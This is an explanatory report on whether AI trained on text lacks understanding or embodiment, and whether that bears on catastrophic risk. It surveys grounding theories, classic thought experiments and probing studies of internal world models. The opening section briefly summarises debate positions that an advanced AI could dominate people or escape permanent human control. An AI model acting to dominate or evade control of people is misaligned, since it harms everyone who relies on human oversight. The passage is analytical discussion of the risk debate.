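# The objection that text-trained AI lacks experience and a body, and whether it bears on AI danger

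## The objection and the systems it is aimed at

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually train in other ways. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Some researchers warn that such systems could one day cause a catastrophe. A common reply is that a program that has only read about the world does not understand it, and so poses no great danger.

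Laid out in steps, the reply runs as follows.

1. The system learned from text.
2. Text without experience of the things it describes does not give understanding.
3. Without understanding, or without a body, a system cannot do what a catastrophe requires, or will not want to.
4. So warnings of AI catastrophe are misplaced.

In this report, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or lasting loss of human control. The term excludes harms to individuals, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfair loan decision. Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses its surroundings, acts on them and can come to harm. A security camera senses its surroundings but doesn't act on them, and a program that moves money between bank accounts acts but has no body to injure. A robot vacuum cleaner meets all three conditions, though only weakly, since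 it can be damaged by falling down stairs.

The objection depends mostly on its third step, which combines three claims. The claim about ability is that a system that does not understand chemistry, people or power grids will fail at anything hard enough to matter. The claim about means is that a system without hands, however clever, cannot culture a virus or guard a building. The claim about motives is that fear, hunger and rivalry belong to creatures with bodies to keep alive, so a system without a body has no reason to harm anyone. Evidence about one claim may not bear on the others. For example, a model that passes every chemistry exam weakens the claim about ability but not the claim about motives. The claims also differ in how much danger they would remove. Incompetent models would be of little use even to a terrorist, but a terrorist could supply both the motive and the hands that a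 competent model lacks.

Sceptics seldom state all of this at once. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract arguments about AI risk from episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They broke each argument into a chain of premises and marked the unstated ones. Three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about a third of their premises about cause and effect unstated. All three claims appear in the arguments about existential risk, mostly separately. Ten speakers argued that current progress offers no credible near-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Five argued that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which AI never went through. One argued that building a bioweapon takes real-world expertise that AI cannot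 supply. Another argued that intelligence arises from brain, body and surroundings together, so improving any single part only creates bottlenecks elsewhere. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, so the extraction looks sound. But the guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of expert opinion, so the counts are best read as a list of arguments in circulation.

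Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, makes a version of the objection. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written to rebut the sceptics, quotes him as saying that the worry confuses real advances in one aspect of AI with the enormous difficulty of building "sentient volitional intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who wants machines to learn from video, is probably the best-known sceptic. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument about danger, it relies on capability arriving gradually and countermeasures keeping pace, rather than on AI's lack of experience. They contrast him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and co-author of the survey, who holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Four speakers in the podcast corpus argue that an advanced AI need not be conscious,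 embodied or humanlike to dominate people, and that its strangeness adds to the danger because people will fail to predict it.

LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. Among root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if all the others were settled, about 40% concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 4% concerned definitions. If that fairly represents the wider debate, agreeing on a definition of "understanding" would do little to settle the disagreement about danger.

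### How developers train a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict data, mostly text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the procedure for text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the strengths of the connections in the network) to make that token more probable in that context.

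When a model trains on the sentence "She put the kettle on and made a pot of tea," it receives everything up to and including "of" and must predict the next token. Early in training, it might give "soup" a probability of 0.10, "coffee" 0.08 and "tea" 0.05, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented). The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, here −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After training on many other texts that mention kettles and pots, the model might give "tea" a probability of 0.70, which lowers the penalty to about 0.36. The model trains on every position in the sentence this way, so it must also predict "kettle" after "She put the".

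To predict better, the model has to learn the regularities that make "tea" likely. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "kettle" and "teapot", end up with vectors that are close together. The objection starts from the fact that this procedure never involves an actual kettle, which is a correct description of pretraining on text.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Sometimes the score comes from people who judge which of two answers is better. It can also come from the task. For example, the model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message, changes the code and tries again, and an automatic test checks whether the result works.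 This is a kind of trial and error, though in an environment of files and commands, because the error messages result from the model's own actions rather than from other people's, as they did in pretraining.

Models take in pictures in much the same way as words. In a method that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, the model receives an image with a caption and predicts whether the two belong together. This training moves the vector for a photograph of a kettle closer to the vector for its caption. Some systems built for robots also learn from camera frames paired with the motor commands that a robot carried out, so they can output movements instead of words.

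### How far "trained only on text" still holds

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was trained only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière list it among the models trained this way, on collections of hundreds of billions of words that included millions of web pages, hundreds of thousands of books and all of English Wikipedia. They class GPT-4, from 2023, with the models also trained on images, so "trained only on text" was an accurate description of OpenAI's leading model for about three years.

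European law has since made this easier to check by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data on a common form. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the form asks for each type of content and its size within broad ranges. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the company's leading model, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours (about 114 years) each of audio and video. But OpenAI adds that the audio and video were partly supplied as transcripts, captions or other descriptive text, and it does not state how much the model received as sound and moving pictures. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text and images as the finished model's inputs and text as its output, with audio and video unsupported. OpenAI also lists tools for the model,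 including web search, a command line and control of a computer.

Anthropic's leading models are closer to the old description. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same top bands for text and images and marks video and audio "Not applicable". Some of the text was probably transcribed speech, since the summary lists speech-to-text models among the sources of synthetic data. The text and image entries both include material for reinforcement learning. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic again lists only text and images as inputs, and counts voice dictation as text.

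Google has moved furthest from text alone. Google (2026) lists speech recordings, sound effects and video, as sequences of image frames, in the training data for its Gemini 3 Pro family. It describes a similar mixture for pretraining Gemma 4, one of its open models, followed by training on instruction, reinforcement learning and human-preference data. In its answers for Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a university project that grades AI developers on disclosure, Google also mentions tool-use data.

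All of this comes from the developers themselves, and they give little detail. The Stanford graders gave Google a score of zero for its answer on how it acquires data. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports finding 80 of the European summaries and none for another 46 models, and describes the existing summaries as vague. The highest size bands have no upper limit, so an outsider cannot work out what share of a model's training came from pictures or sound. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic declares anything in the row for other kinds of data, where a robot's sensor readings would presumably go.

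A fair version of the objection's first step for late 2026 would be that the system learned from text and images, in some cases also from sound and video, and then from scored practice at tasks, without ever having a body of its own. A sceptic can accept this version and still argue that a photograph of a fire conveys no more warmth than the word does, and that watching recordings of other people's lives is not the same as living one. But the sceptic now needs an argument about recordings and practice as well as one about text.

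### Five senses of grounding

The second step is often shortened to the claim that language models are "ungrounded". Grounding is whatever connects a system's words or internal states to the things they are about. Researchers use the word for several quite different connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. The kettle example can illustrate each one.

- Referential grounding makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing in the world. "The kettle is broken", on a note in a kitchen, is about the kettle in that kitchen.
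- Sensorimotor grounding connects words and things through perception and bodily action. For someone who makes tea every morning, "kettle" goes with the weight of a full one, the sound of the boil and a hand jerking back from hot metal.
- Relational grounding ties a word to other words. A kettle is a vessel with a spout for boiling water, and a person who had never seen one could learn that much from a dictionary.
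- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing. Someone asks for the kettle, a friend points to the red one with a questioning look, and a nod settles it.
- Epistemic grounding links a word to a store of information, as when the owner looks up the kettle's wattage in the manual.

Next-word training gives a language model relational grounding almost by design, so it is a mistake to call the model ungrounded without saying in which sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that models can have epistemic grounding, either because they query a database or because their parameters hold many facts. A text-only model plainly lacks sensorimotor grounding. Training on images supplies some of the perceptual part but none of the motor part.

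Referential grounding is the harder case. Coelho Mollo and Millière take it to be the sense of grounding that decides whether a model's internal states have meaning of their own, and they argue that some language models achieve it. They think neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for it. They set sensorimotor grounding aside because it connects one representation to another. Linking the word "kettle" to an inner picture of a kettle does not explain what makes the picture a picture of kettles. They do not claim that any model understands what it writes, since they think grounded internal states are unlikely to be enough for understanding. Defending the second step of the objection therefore requires arguing either that a system without bodily experience cannot refer to things or that reference without such experience is not enough, and then that understanding consists in whatever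 is missing.

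## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Most of the case that meaning cannot be learned from text alone comes from three thought experiments: the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's Chinese dictionary (1990), and an octopus imagined by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Each describes someone or something with plenty of symbols but no contact with what they stand for. The three arguments have different conclusions, and only the octopus gives any reason to expect that a text-trained system will fail at something. People tend to conflate them because they look alike. Kennington (2026), for example, draws a single conclusion from Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

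### The Chinese Room

Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, and he uses the rule book to choose which characters to write in reply, going only by the shapes of the characters on the slip. Someone might pass in a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant when the waiter brings him a burnt hamburger, and then ask whether the man ate it. Searle follows the rules and hands back the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger. He supposes that the rules are good enough for his replies to pass as a native speaker's.

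1. A computer running a program only handles symbols by their shape, according to rules.
2. The man in the room does everything that a computer running a Chinese-answering program does.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument, if sound, applies to more than systems trained on text, and it doesn't quite prove what the objection needs. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Searle aimed it at neural networks as well as hand-written programs. He also thought it covered robots. If a camera were connected to the room, its signals would reach the man as more symbols he cannot read. Anyone who thinks that senses and a body would give a program understanding therefore has to disagree with Searle. He also grants that the room answers perfectly, so no test result could count for or against him, and his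 argument doesn't support the claim about ability.

The best-known answer is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of the system running the program, along with the rule book, the slips and the scratch paper, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system. Likewise, nobody supposes that a single processor chip understands what ChatGPT writes. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply answer that such a man would have a second set of abilities that he cannot draw on in English, and that when he says "I don't understand Chinese" he is reporting only on the abilities he uses in English.

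The systems reply exposes a gap between steps 3 and 4, because what is true of a part can be false of the whole, and having the man memorise the rules doesn't close it. But the reply shows only that the man's lack of understanding doesn't settle whether the whole understands. It gives no positive reason to think that the whole does. It has also become harder to say what the whole is, because developers now build agents, which are AI systems that take many steps towards a goal by using tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any meaning in such a system belongs to the language model, to a planning component, or to the entire loop of model, memory and tools.

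### The dictionary

Harnad set understanding aside and asked how symbols inside a machine could be about anything independently of the people who read them. Suppose that a learner who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of shapes leads only to more strings. A string's shape doesn't give it meaning, and the dictionary contains only strings, so the learner can't get from the word for "horse" to a horse by looking up definitions. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. If the argument is sound, definitions alone cannot give symbols a meaning of their own, and something besides symbols is needed.

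Harnad thought that machines could still have meaning if engineers joined a symbolic program to a neural network that tied its basic symbols to sensory input. He was criticizing the symbolic AI of his time. In SHRDLU, a 1968 program that moved virtual blocks on command, "red" referred to red blocks because the programmer, Terry Winograd, had written the link by hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that a language model's vectors are not arbitrary labels of this sort, because their positions reflect how people use the words. To apply the dictionary argument to language models, a sceptic must also argue that a record of how people use words can no more supply meaning than a dictionary can.

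Later research on dictionaries suggests that a learner would need direct experience to learn only a small set of words. Someone who knows horses and stripes, for example, can learn "zebra" from a definition. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad puts the smallest set of words that can define all the others at perhaps 1,000, drawn from those that children learn earliest. A child who has learned these by handling things and making mistakes can learn the rest from books, or even from a language model, because on Harnad's account only the learner's words need to be grounded in experience. A text-only model has learned none of the 1,000 this way, so he thinks it can never begin to learn what words mean.

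Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. The word "overdraft" fits their view well, since nobody learns it by having an overdraft pointed out to them. To have the concept is to know that it involves an account, that withdrawals have exceeded the balance, and that the bank will probably charge for it. Text contains all of this. On their view, if a system learned enough such connections, its concepts would have meaning without any contact with the things they refer to.

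Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, answer that the roles of human concepts rest on sensory experience and social practice, so a model that reproduces the pattern of those roles lacks what they rest on. They grant that models contain systematic relations between representations, but deny that these amount to "the kind of meaning that characterises human cognition". This leaves open whether the relations amount to some other kind of meaning.

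The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is a harder case for Piantadosi and Hill. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have said the same things about what they called "water", such as that it boils, freezes and puts out fires. The word would have had the same role on both planets, but it would have referred to H₂O on one and XYZ on the other. So a word's role among other words cannot be all that fixes what it refers to. A sceptic can therefore accept that a model learns the role of "water" from text and still ask what connects the word to the liquid in Earth's rivers.

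### The octopus

In Bender and Koller's story, two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen life on land, taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting what each of them will say. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the person at the other end says that an angry bear is coming and that they have some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and cannot help.

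Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between the forms of language and what speakers intend to convey with them, which is usually something about the world outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because text supplies only the forms and nobody can learn a relation from just one of the two things it relates. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) notes that Bender and Koller also make a stronger claim, that such a system cannot even behave as if it had learned meaning, because nothing in the text determines how to interpret the text. This stronger claim makes their argument the most useful of the three to someone who doubts that AI is dangerous, and also the easiest to refute.

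This argument's weak point is its assumption that text carries only form. The people on the islands talk about their surroundings, so what they say depends partly on what is there. If one reports that the tide is out and the other replies that it's time to collect mussels, a listener can pick up that low tides and mussels go together. An octopus that has overheard two people for a few months will have few such clues about bears, while a language model's training text contains many, including advice from people who have met a bear. The octopus is helpless partly because of where it lives and partly because it has overheard so little, so it is a poor guide to what a language model will be able to answer.

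### When assertions give meaning away

Bender and Koller also asked whether a system could learn what computer code does by reading it without running it. They saw tests as one possible way to do this. A programmer might write the line "x = 3" followed by "assert x == 3", which checks that x has the value 3. Since programmers mostly write tests that pass, a reader could work out from enough of them what the equals sign does. Prose offers similar evidence, because people mostly try to say true things. A reader could learn from "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" that two descriptions fit one animal.

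Merrill and colleagues asked whether such assertions could ever be enough. They gave an imaginary learner an oracle that reveals whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is far more information than any collection of text contains. In symbols, if ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in the surrounding text κ, the oracle returns 1 when ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ and 0 otherwise. For each expression, the learner may ask the oracle a finite number of questions and must then store a representation. A second procedure, without access to the oracle, must use two stored representations and a context to determine whether the two expressions have the same value there. The learner counts as emulating the language's meaning if this procedure is correct for all expressions in all contexts.

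Meaning can be learned from text alone when every expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Sums of whole numbers have it. To represent "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+2". The first match is "4", so the learner stores the position of "4" in the list. The first match for "1+3" is also "4". Two sums get the same stored number exactly when they have the same value, and the method works for every strongly transparent language.

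Learning meaning from text alone can fail when an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small programming languages, each with its own hidden number M, which is either a whole number or infinity. Each program contains a function that returns True if a number n written in that program is less than M, and False otherwise. Calling the function is always equivalent to writing True only if M is infinite. Suppose the learner asks the oracle whether the two are equivalent when n is 10, 500 and 1,000, and gets a yes each time. Those answers fit an infinite M, but they also fit M = 1,001, in which case the function returns False once n reaches 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M just above the largest n will produce the same answers as infinity. So no learner can emulate every language in the family.

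Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there. Their result depends heavily on a strict test, which allows no mistakes and puts no limit on n. They note that with a limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. A human programmer who did not already know M would also fail the unlimited version if restricted to the same questions. The positive result is also weaker evidence for learning meaning from text than it looks, because the learner who succeeds at arithmetic knows that "2+2" and "1+3" belong together, but not that either could be a number of sheep. Piantadosi and Hill could count that as the beginning of meaning, while Harnad could reply that the learner has only linked symbols to other symbols, as a dictionary does.

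Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a limit from probability instead. They let M stand for what a speaker means, U for the words spoken and C for the context, and measure uncertainty as entropy, written H. The uncertainty that the words alone leave about the meaning then splits in two:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the doubt that remains for a listener who knows the context, and the second is the doubt that the context would remove. As the total rises, the upper limit on how often any system can recover the meaning from the words falls, however the system was trained.

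Mandarin can be used to test this because its speakers often drop pronouns. Asked after dinner, the Chinese for "have chewing gum?" means "do *you* have chewing gum?", as anyone at the table can tell. Cheng and Cotterell tried to identify the pronoun in each of 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles from the line alone. About a fifth of the lines had a dropped pronoun. They calculated that the highest possible accuracy was about 93%. A crude rule (use the pronoun if the line contains one, otherwise guess "I") got 85% right. Decoders built on six fairly small models did little better, although three had also been trained on images.

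A Chinese reader who saw the same lines without the pictures would be limited in the same way. The limit therefore applies to interpreting isolated remarks, and it doesn't show that a model cannot learn what "chewing gum" means. Much of the missing context is also text, since Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of C, and a chatbot normally has that. Their result does support the weaker objection that a system with only the words will sometimes misread a speaker whose meaning would be clear to someone who could see the room.

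### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that a model may receive only text, but deny that text is bare form. In their example, ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but the ants haven't said anything that could be wrong.

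Luke has never met Peano, and everything he believes about him comes from one false sentence he read. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke refers to Peano because he picked up the name from people who had it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Deference to experts can also determine what a word refers to. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, yet when one of them points at an elm and says "that's a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches. This view, known as externalism, goes back to Putnam and Saul Kripke.

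If externalism is right, the words in a model's training data already refer to things, whether or not the model can identify what those things are. Whether the model's own words also refer depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model appears to belong, since it uses words much as people do, but they don't claim to have proved it.

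This answers Harnad better than it answers Bender and Koller, who asked whether a model could *learn* what words refer to. Luke's word refers to Peano although Luke has learned almost nothing about him. This kind of reference also doesn't affect what a system can do, because it depends on a word's history, and two systems with different histories could write exactly the same sentences. A sceptic may fairly object that it requires too little to be a sign of understanding, but by the same reasoning, lacking it wouldn't show that a system is incompetent.

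Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no meaning at all. Suppose that Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else present can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners would naturally choose a reading that makes the sentence true. They conclude that her intention settles what "bat" means here. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could have had another meaning, and only a speaker's intentions settle which conventions are in force. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. They argue that language models have no such intentions,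 so nothing makes their outputs mean one thing rather than another.

Mandelkern and Linzen have a partial reply. If the required intention is to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, then Luke is a counterexample, since he means to talk about whoever proved the theorem and ends up talking about Peano. It is harder to deny that reference requires a weaker intention, merely to use the name as others do. Whether a language model could have that intention depends on what an intention is. When a model writes three paragraphs about a bat's hunting habits, something inside it keeps the text about the animal rather than the cricket bat, but someone who thinks of intentions as conscious purposes will not accept that as an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs, so outputs that are "meaningless" in their sense can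 still be a good source on organic chemistry.

Coelho Mollo and Millière look to a model's training for what could connect its internal states to things in the world. On their account, an internal state refers to something when it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of intermediaries, and a process of selection, such as evolution, learning or training, must have kept the state because carrying that information helped.

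A text-only model might meet both conditions for the metal lead in the following way. People measured lead's melting point and wrote it down, so the text carries information about lead. After pretraining, developers train the model further and reward accuracy, among other things. Whether "327 °C" is accurate depends on lead itself, however many sentences agree with it. Training therefore strengthens the internal states that produce the right answer, because they carry the right information. Such a state acquires the function of carrying that information, and it can misrepresent lead because it can perform that function badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that pretraining alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a model can predict the next legal move better if it keeps track of the board.

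One reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Another pointed to the controllers engineers use to regulate machinery, whose internal states people have also chosen because they guide successful behaviour. If those states refer to things in the world, the standard for reference may be too low. The objection has some force, but Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that controllers meet the standard, because they do not claim that reference brings understanding. They also admit that models differ from animals in depending entirely on human intermediaries, though people too rely on testimony for what they know about quarks and ancient cities. They allow that a model's states, if they have content, may be about features of the world for which people have no concept.

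### Circumventing the problem or cheating

Floridi and colleagues agree that text carries the imprint of the world and deny that a model can ground its words by learning from it. They compare two routes to an answer. A person with a question can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or else prompt a model and interpret its output. The model's route counts as sound when everything the person gets from the output is also available from the texts:

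P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the person's situation, and each P is a set of propositions. Anything in the first set but not in the second is a hallucination, even if it is true. For example, a chatbot run by the payments company Klarna correctly answered a user's request for help with Python code. This still counts as a failure, because the company's documents, which were supposed to be the bot's source, contain nothing about Python.

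People also have a direct link to the world through experience. Floridi and colleagues draw this link as an arrow, and they draw no such arrow for the model. They conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem by using text written by people who had already solved it. On this view, images and web searches don't help because they only add more human-made content. Present-day robots don't help either, because they process sensor data without experiencing anything.

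The mathematics cannot settle this, because Floridi and colleagues assume from the start that the arrow is missing from the diagram. Their reason for denying robots the arrow is also weak. A retina sends coded signals to the brain, and the brain processes signals too, so processing representations can't by itself disqualify a machine. Their argument about accountability is better. Someone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France takes on a commitment, and other people can ask for reasons and hold the speaker responsible. Floridi and colleagues say a model takes on no commitments. That may well be true, but it concerns who answers for a claim and has little to do with whether the system can get the claim right. They also hold that a system without grounding is bound to hallucinate, but grounded people make unsupported claims as well, and the framework doesn't predict how often a model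 will.

Harnad thinks "circumvent" is too kind, and calls it cheating. He says the models pass a test of conversation by drawing on a superhuman database of what grounded people have written. He also finds the experience arrow too passive. For him, meaning requires the capacity to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, and to learn this through trial, error and correction, as a forager learns which mushrooms to pick. Only a robot whose abilities in the world matched its abilities with words would qualify. So although Harnad is as sceptical about language models as anyone in this debate, he expects the right robot to have meaning, while Searle holds that no program would give it understanding. Like Searle, Harnad grants the verbal performance, since he says the models pass the test, even if by cheating.

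Kennington's primer for newcomers takes a milder sceptical view. Kennington writes that a model trained only on text "has no notion of the concrete meaning of words". People know what chairs are because they have seen them and sat in them, and nobody can define "red" for someone who has never seen it. He recalls asking ChatGPT whether it had ever seen an apple, and it replied that it had never seen anything. That is weak evidence, because developers train chatbots in how to describe themselves. But he also accepts that text can provide some linguistic meaning, that abstract words such as "democracy" are often defined by other words, and that models learn from text what objects are for. The remaining doubt is mostly about words for things that people can see and touch, and whether those things matter to a machine in any way.

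The philosopher David Chalmers (2023) challenges the assumption, common in much of this debate, that thinking requires senses. He argues that there could be a pure thinker, a mind with no senses that can still think about subjects such as mathematics. If so, lacking senses doesn't by itself show that a language model cannot think, though the argument doesn't show that any model does. The argument is more convincing for some subjects than for others, since it's fairly easy to imagine a mind without senses grasping prime numbers and much harder to imagine it grasping what a kettle is. On that point, Chalmers and Kennington disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

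### What is in dispute besides the word "meaning"

Roughly, a question is one of definition rather than fact if two people would still disagree about it after getting every measurement they could want. Bender and Koller's prediction that a text-trained system will be unable to help when the bear appears is a factual claim, because a long enough run of good answers to problems not in the training data would refute it. Whether a model has internal states that track things in the world is also a question of fact, as is whether a robot that learned by handling objects would use words more reliably than a model that only read about them.

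Measurements would not settle other disagreements. Coelho Mollo and Millière largely agree with Floridi and colleagues about how information gets from Paris, through human writers, into a model, but they disagree about whether a link that runs entirely through other people counts as grounding. Similarly, a dispute over whether the word "bat" on a screen means anything without an intention behind it is largely about what a theory of meaning is for. The answer may matter for deciding who is responsible for a statement, but it would not change which statements a model produces.

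Searle's question fits neither group. If understanding is a conscious grasp of what one is saying, the room either has it or doesn't, and no choice of definition will change that. But Searle designed the case so that the room's behavior could not show which is true.

Potts, Icard and colleagues reviewed the debate in *Philosophy of understanding* (2021). They judged that scepticism about future models might be premature, and knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language. Since then, arguments about definitions have refined the positions more than changed them. The questions of fact are easier to make progress on, because researchers can look inside a trained model for the states that Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires.

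## What text-trained models represent about the world

How often people mention two things together in writing depends partly on how those things are related. Suppose a collection of travel writing mentions the invented towns of Ashby and Marlow together 900 times, Marlow and Thornton 900 times, and Ashby and Thornton only 200 times. If writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together, Marlow probably lies between the other two. With enough towns, a statistical method called multidimensional scaling can turn such counts into a rough map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, cite earlier researchers who used simple methods like this to recover relative positions from real text, though only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations.

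The counts don't determine which way is north, because a map turned upside down fits them just as well. A sentence such as "Thornton is an hour's drive north of Marlow" would settle the direction, but no amount of counting shows what Thornton looks like.

Keeping track of where towns are would help a language model continue "We left Thornton at nine, and by ten we were in", even though pretraining doesn't involve drawing maps. Training might therefore produce a world model, an internal representation of how surroundings are arranged and how they change. Or it might produce only a very long list of word associations. Researchers can find out which by examining the model's internals.

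### Probes and how they mislead

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a simple statistical model trained to predict some property from them. To test for geographic information, researchers run thousands of place names through the language model and record the activations a for each name. They then find the table of weights W that brings Wa as close as possible to each place's true latitude and longitude, and test the probe on places that weren't used to fit it. If its predictions are accurate, the activations carry information about location.

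That finding is weaker than it sounds. Even a network with random parameters preserves some information about its input, so a probe's score means little until researchers compare it with the score on an untrained network. A probe can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a model records only which country a town is in. The probe could learn from its own training examples where France is, place every French town in the middle of France, and score fairly well. Leaving a whole country out of the probe's training helps researchers detect this problem.

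The model may also contain the information without using it, just as a thermometer in a drawer tracks the temperature of the room without affecting the heating. Researchers check for this by editing the activations and seeing whether the model's output changes to match.

### A board game learned from transcripts

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change squares far from the new disc, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the resulting position.

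Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. They represented each move as one of 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and didn't tell the model that the squares formed a board. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorization can't explain this, because when they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model, its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

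They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes trained on an untrained network. To see whether the model used this information, they edited the activations so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, which changes the set of legal moves. Measured against the legal moves on the changed board, the model wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edits worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, which the model could not have seen in training.

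The low error rate required a probe with an extra layer of processing. Linear probes like those described above were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the labels caused these errors. Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the labels swap after every turn. With discs labelled this way, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time, and adding one list of numbers to the activations was enough to flip a disc. When a probe fails, then, the researchers may only have looked for the wrong property.

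Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game, the model often computes the legal moves before its representation of the board is complete. They suggest that it may have shortcuts for boards with few empty squares. The model does use its internal board, but that board only partly explains how it plays.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%, or 22–37% for models trained on the much smaller set of real tournament games. Pretraining on ordinary language often made them worse at the game. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a simple mapping could match the internal states of different models, and they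 take this as a counterexample to the arguments of Harnad and of Bender and Koller. That conclusion goes too far, because a match between two models connects one set of representations to another, which a defender of the dictionary argument can accept.

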